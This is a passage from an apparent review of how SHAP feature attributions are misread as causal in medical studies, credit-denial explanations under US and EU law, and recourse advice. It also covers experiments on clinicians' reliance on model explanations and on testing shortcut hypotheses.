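Agreement between explanations is a useful guide to whether a ranking is right, since a correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 63% of the variation in SHAP's strength score. It is a poor guide to direction, accounting for 11% of the variation in SHAP's direction score. For that score, it is also no better a guide than agreement between predictions, although Wang and colleagues describe agreement between explanations as consistently more informative. Models can also agree because they share a mistake. For example, all good models of the length of a hospital stay would give the thermometer reading the same positive weight, although warming the thermometer would not lengthen anyone's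 stay.

### Medical caveats and medical advice

Many medical papers now state that SHAP does not show causation. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts which patients will be severely disabled or dead three months after a haemorrhage deep in the brain. The paper includes the caveat about causation and describes its results as hypotheses, but its results section states that a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 37 °C and a body mass index above 30 "all elevated the risk of poor outcome", and calls certain features of the brain scans the main risk drivers.

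The study's other figures give reason to doubt even the weaker claim that these features are associated with the outcome. The most important feature was a score for consciousness on admission, followed in the text by age, heart rate and respiratory rate. The averages of the last three did not differ significantly between patients with good and poor outcomes (p > 0.1 for each). These three features may be suppressors, or may matter only in combination or at extreme values. Their importance may also be due to chance in a small sample, because only 56 of the 254 patients had a poor outcome, about four for each of the model's 14 features.

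Luo and colleagues base their advice on the risk score rather than the feature ranking, and they do not advise doctors to change the top-ranked features. They suggest that, once other hospitals have validated the model, high-risk patients could receive closer monitoring, tighter blood pressure control and early rehabilitation, while low-risk patients could perhaps avoid long stays in intensive care. The suggestion for low-risk patients carries the same danger as the pneumonia model. The score predicts outcomes under the care that patients received, so a patient may have a low score because intensive care works. Luo and colleagues also call for trials of whether decisions based on the model improve outcomes, which could reveal this problem.

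*An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping*, a study of cognitive decline, treats walking speed as a predictor and not a cause, and gives raising a patient's walking speed as its example of an action that SHAP cannot justify. Yet it then picks out walking speed as a modifiable feature in the ranking and turns to existing guidelines for ways to intervene on it. If trials support those guidelines, the advice may be good, but the trials justify it, and the ranking only determined which feature the advice was about.

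Slow walking may be an early sign of the same decline in the brain that the model is meant to predict. Adding other measures of that decline to the model would not necessarily remove the credit for walking. Suppose biological ageing, a, fully determines a person's risk, so y = a. Nobody can measure or change it. The model has the person's calendar age, r = a + d, and the slowness of their walk, s = a + e, where a, d and e are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor is

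f = (r + s) / 3

Walking speed has the same weight and average importance as age, but training someone to walk faster would not change a or y. The model takes age into account, but cannot do so fully because calendar age is an imperfect measure of ageing.

Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) review research on cancer and lifestyle in *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* and warn of this kind of proxy, a highly ranked feature that stands in for a confounder nobody can modify. Their evidence is a simulation from *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* (Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues, 2025), and they present no data of their own on how common such proxies are.

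Coupland and colleagues generated 100,000 life histories from birth to age 16, using patterns from a Danish cohort. Each history recorded the mother's age at birth, the parents' ethnicity, whether a parent had diabetes, and yearly counts of three kinds of childhood adversity. Twelve rules then determined who became ill. Under the simplest rule, a child became ill after at least one loss, such as a death in the family, in the first two years of life. Under other rules, illness depended on the order of events, on repetition, or on two kinds of adversity occurring close together.

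The researchers trained six types of model and compared the SHAP values with the rules. The explanations often failed to match the causes, even when the models' predictions were excellent. This may be because the study was designed so that adversity in one year made adversity in the next more likely, and the family's characteristics affected adversity in every year. A loss at age three is therefore a sign of an earlier loss, even though it does no harm under the simplest rule. A public health agency that relied on such a sign could aim its help at the wrong age.

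Limiting the ranking to things people can change does not solve the problem. *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus* analyses six features chosen in advance as modifiable, including diet, sleep, smoking and physical activity. It simulates changes to these features and correctly describes them as changes to a model's inputs. But its data were collected at a single point in time, when some people may already have improved their diet because a doctor had warned them about their blood sugar. In such data a good diet can look harmful, and the simulation would reproduce this pattern.

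Doctors can sometimes tell that an attribution has the wrong sign because they know what to expect. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes a hypothetical model that fails to separate the effect of meals from that of exercise, which lowers blood glucose. SHAP could then show carbohydrates lowering blood glucose, which anyone who treats diabetes would recognise as wrong. Nobody has such expectations about "Wavelet_0363", a scan feature in the haemorrhage study, so a wrong sign there would be harder to notice.

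Other papers describe feature rankings in causal language or explicitly reject a causal reading. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension* calls body mass index a "core risk driver" because of a pattern in SHAP plots. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, which predicts calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, ranks age and sex highest but warns that the features share information and that their ranks do not establish independent effects.

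A caveat about causation can also shape a paper's recommendations. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted the chance of a live birth from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment. The woman's age and embryo quality had the highest SHAP importance, at 0.49 and 0.45. Fu and colleagues state that these values do not show that changing either factor would change the chance of a birth. They recommend the model for counselling patients and for deciding which data to collect, neither of which requires a causal claim.

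Even here, a feature's name could mislead a reader. "Embryo quality" runs from 1 to 5, but it also encodes how many embryos the clinic transferred. Grade 3 means one high-quality embryo and grade 5 means two, so a patient can move from grade 3 to grade 5 by having a second high-quality embryo transferred, without having better embryos. Fu and colleagues warn against reading the scale as a grade for each embryo, but in their discussion they also describe it as a series of improvements in the embryo's form.

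By contrast, *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* describes Shapley values as an established method for quantifying causal effects and a useful guide to treatment. It also says that they do not necessarily predict what a treatment will change, since an operation may alter several variables at once and patients adjust how they walk. Identifying what contributes to a patient's limp is a separate problem from predicting the result of an operation. A causal model could help with both, but a surgeon choosing an operation needs the prediction.

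### Reasons that the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants who are denied credit to the specific, principal reasons. It is not enough to tell them that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

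The rule about factors actually scored affects the choice of attribution method. For the lender that scores only postcodes, a notice based on conditional SHAP could wrongly give income as a reason, while one based on marginal SHAP would not.

The commentary describes two ways for lenders that add up points to select the principal reasons, without prescribing either. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken either over all applicants or over those who only just passed. In an additive model, comparing with all applicants gives exactly the marginal Shapley values. Comparing with those who only just passed gives the values one would get by drawing the stand-ins for unknown features only from that group.

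Suppose the pass mark is 80 and an applicant scores 60:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 50 | −20 | 34 | −4 |
| Credit history | 25 | 32 | −7 | 28 | −3 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 11 | −6 | 18 | −13 |
| Total | 60 | 93 | −33 | 80 | −20 |

The main reason is income under the first method and length of residence under the second. In this example, people with low incomes who pass tend to make up for it with a long stay at the same address. Both reasons are true of the decision, and the regulation accepts either method. The applicant sees only the reason given, and probably does not know that it depends on a comparison group.

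Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

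Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but covers only high-risk systems, so postponing the rules would make it less clear when people can rely on the right it grants.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that under European data protection law, people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data in automated decisions, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

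That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, which is closer to advice than a list of principal reasons is. But neither the American nor the European rules require lenders to tell people how to become better borrowers. An accurate explanation of a refusal may cite something the applicant cannot change, or something that would change the score without making the applicant a better borrower.

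### Advice that improves only the score

Recourse is advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) points out that such advice can amount to gaming the model, because an action can lead the model to accept someone without improving the quality it is meant to predict.

Suppose a lender wants to know how much money an applicant has left each month to repay a loan, y. It depends on the applicant's earnings, q, and on spending and other circumstances, u. The lender cannot observe y, but it sees q and the applicant's bank balance, b, which also depends on the timing of bills, e:

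y = q + u
b = y + e

Let q, u and e be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that 0 stands for the average. The difference b − q equals u + e, and on average half of it comes from u. The best prediction of y is therefore

f = q + ½(b − q) = ½q + ½b

The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0. An applicant with q = −1 and b = −1 has a score of −1, and each feature has a Shapley value of −0.5. By their Shapley values, the two features matter equally. A tool that finds the smallest change in a single feature needed for approval would also treat them equally, since raising either one by 2 gives a score of 0.

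| Action | Earnings | Balance | Score | Expected ability to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Borrow 2 from a friend on the day of the application | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Raise earnings by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borrowing from a friend gets the loan approved, but the applicant is no more able to repay than before and now has two debts. Raising earnings by only 1 also gets the loan approved, because the balance rises with earnings, and in this case the applicant can repay more. The tool overstated how much extra income the applicant needed because it changed earnings while holding the balance fixed.

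If many applicants borrow for a day to raise their account balance, the balance will become a weaker predictor of ability to repay, and a lender that retrains its model will give it less weight. An applicant who followed the advice and has to apply again may then be turned down.

The lender could stop using the balance, but the best prediction would then be q, and the average squared error would rise from 0.5 to 1, because the balance carries information about u that earnings do not. Some people with modest earnings and careful habits would lose their loans. König and colleagues instead separate the advice from the prediction. Their method recommends only actions likely to improve the real outcome, and uses causal knowledge to build predictors that stay accurate after people act. The model in the example already stays accurate after a rise in earnings, as the last row of the table shows.

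The method requires knowing which variables cause which, and the lender's data do not show this. The conclusion in the example depends on the claim that the balance is an effect of being able to repay. If a larger balance instead protected people against missed payments after an unexpected bill, telling applicants to save would be good advice.

### How readers use attributions

People can misread an attribution even when its caption is accurate. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed 11 professional data scientists and surveyed another 197. The participants used SHAP and readable additive models like the one for pneumonia. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the plots showed. If specialists struggle to read a plot of their own model, an applicant or a patient will probably find it harder.

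Explanations may also fail to help people notice that a model is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute breathing failure from patient descriptions that included chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others from a model with a deliberate bias, such as treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Some also saw a map of the image areas behind the prediction. The table shows the change in their accuracy from a baseline of 73%.

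| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and image map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The maps for the biased models pointed to areas that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a careful reader had a chance to notice the problem. Yet with the maps, clinicians recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. They were looking at a single patient and could not rerun the model.

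According to a systematic review that Barki and colleagues cite, 83% of studies of explainable AI for cancer excluded clinicians from development or evaluation, and 87% did not rigorously assess the explanations.

### Testing the explanation

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who found in 2021 that COVID-19 detectors relied partly on the side markers of chest X-rays, also began with image maps. Their maps highlighted parts of the lungs as well as the markers, so a reader looking for reassurance could have concluded that the detectors relied on the lungs. The researchers treated the markers' influence as a hypothesis and tested it by swapping the markers. If this had changed the output no more than swapping random patches, they would have had to drop the hypothesis.

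They also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The network's changes included the markers. This is better evidence than agreement between two similar attribution methods, because the redrawing network learned from the images and did not use the detectors' attributions.

Performance fell sharply in tests at other hospitals, which different scanners or sicker patients could have caused. The suspicion about markers led to a more specific diagnosis, that a network could use any difference between the sources of the positive and negative images to help guess the label. Collecting more images, the obvious remedy for the fall, would not have fixed this problem if they came from the same sources. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a shortcut can work at a new hospital too, so good results there do not prove that a network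 has learned to recognise the disease.

These experiments tested a claim about the models, and the researchers could run them on a computer. A hypothesis about the world needs different evidence. Wang and colleagues give the example of a study that used SHAP to find features that might matter for restaurants' survival, then used causal forests to estimate the features' causal effects. This is better than reading the effects from the SHAP ranking, but with observational data the result still depends on having measured the confounders.

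A semiconductor manufacturer could test changes based on an explanation because it controlled the production process. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used Shapley values to identify the production steps most closely related to faulty transistor chips, and chose improvements for those steps. They then ran a field experiment in the factory, which showed that the changes were worth keeping. Losses from faulty chips were 21.7% lower than the average in their earlier data.
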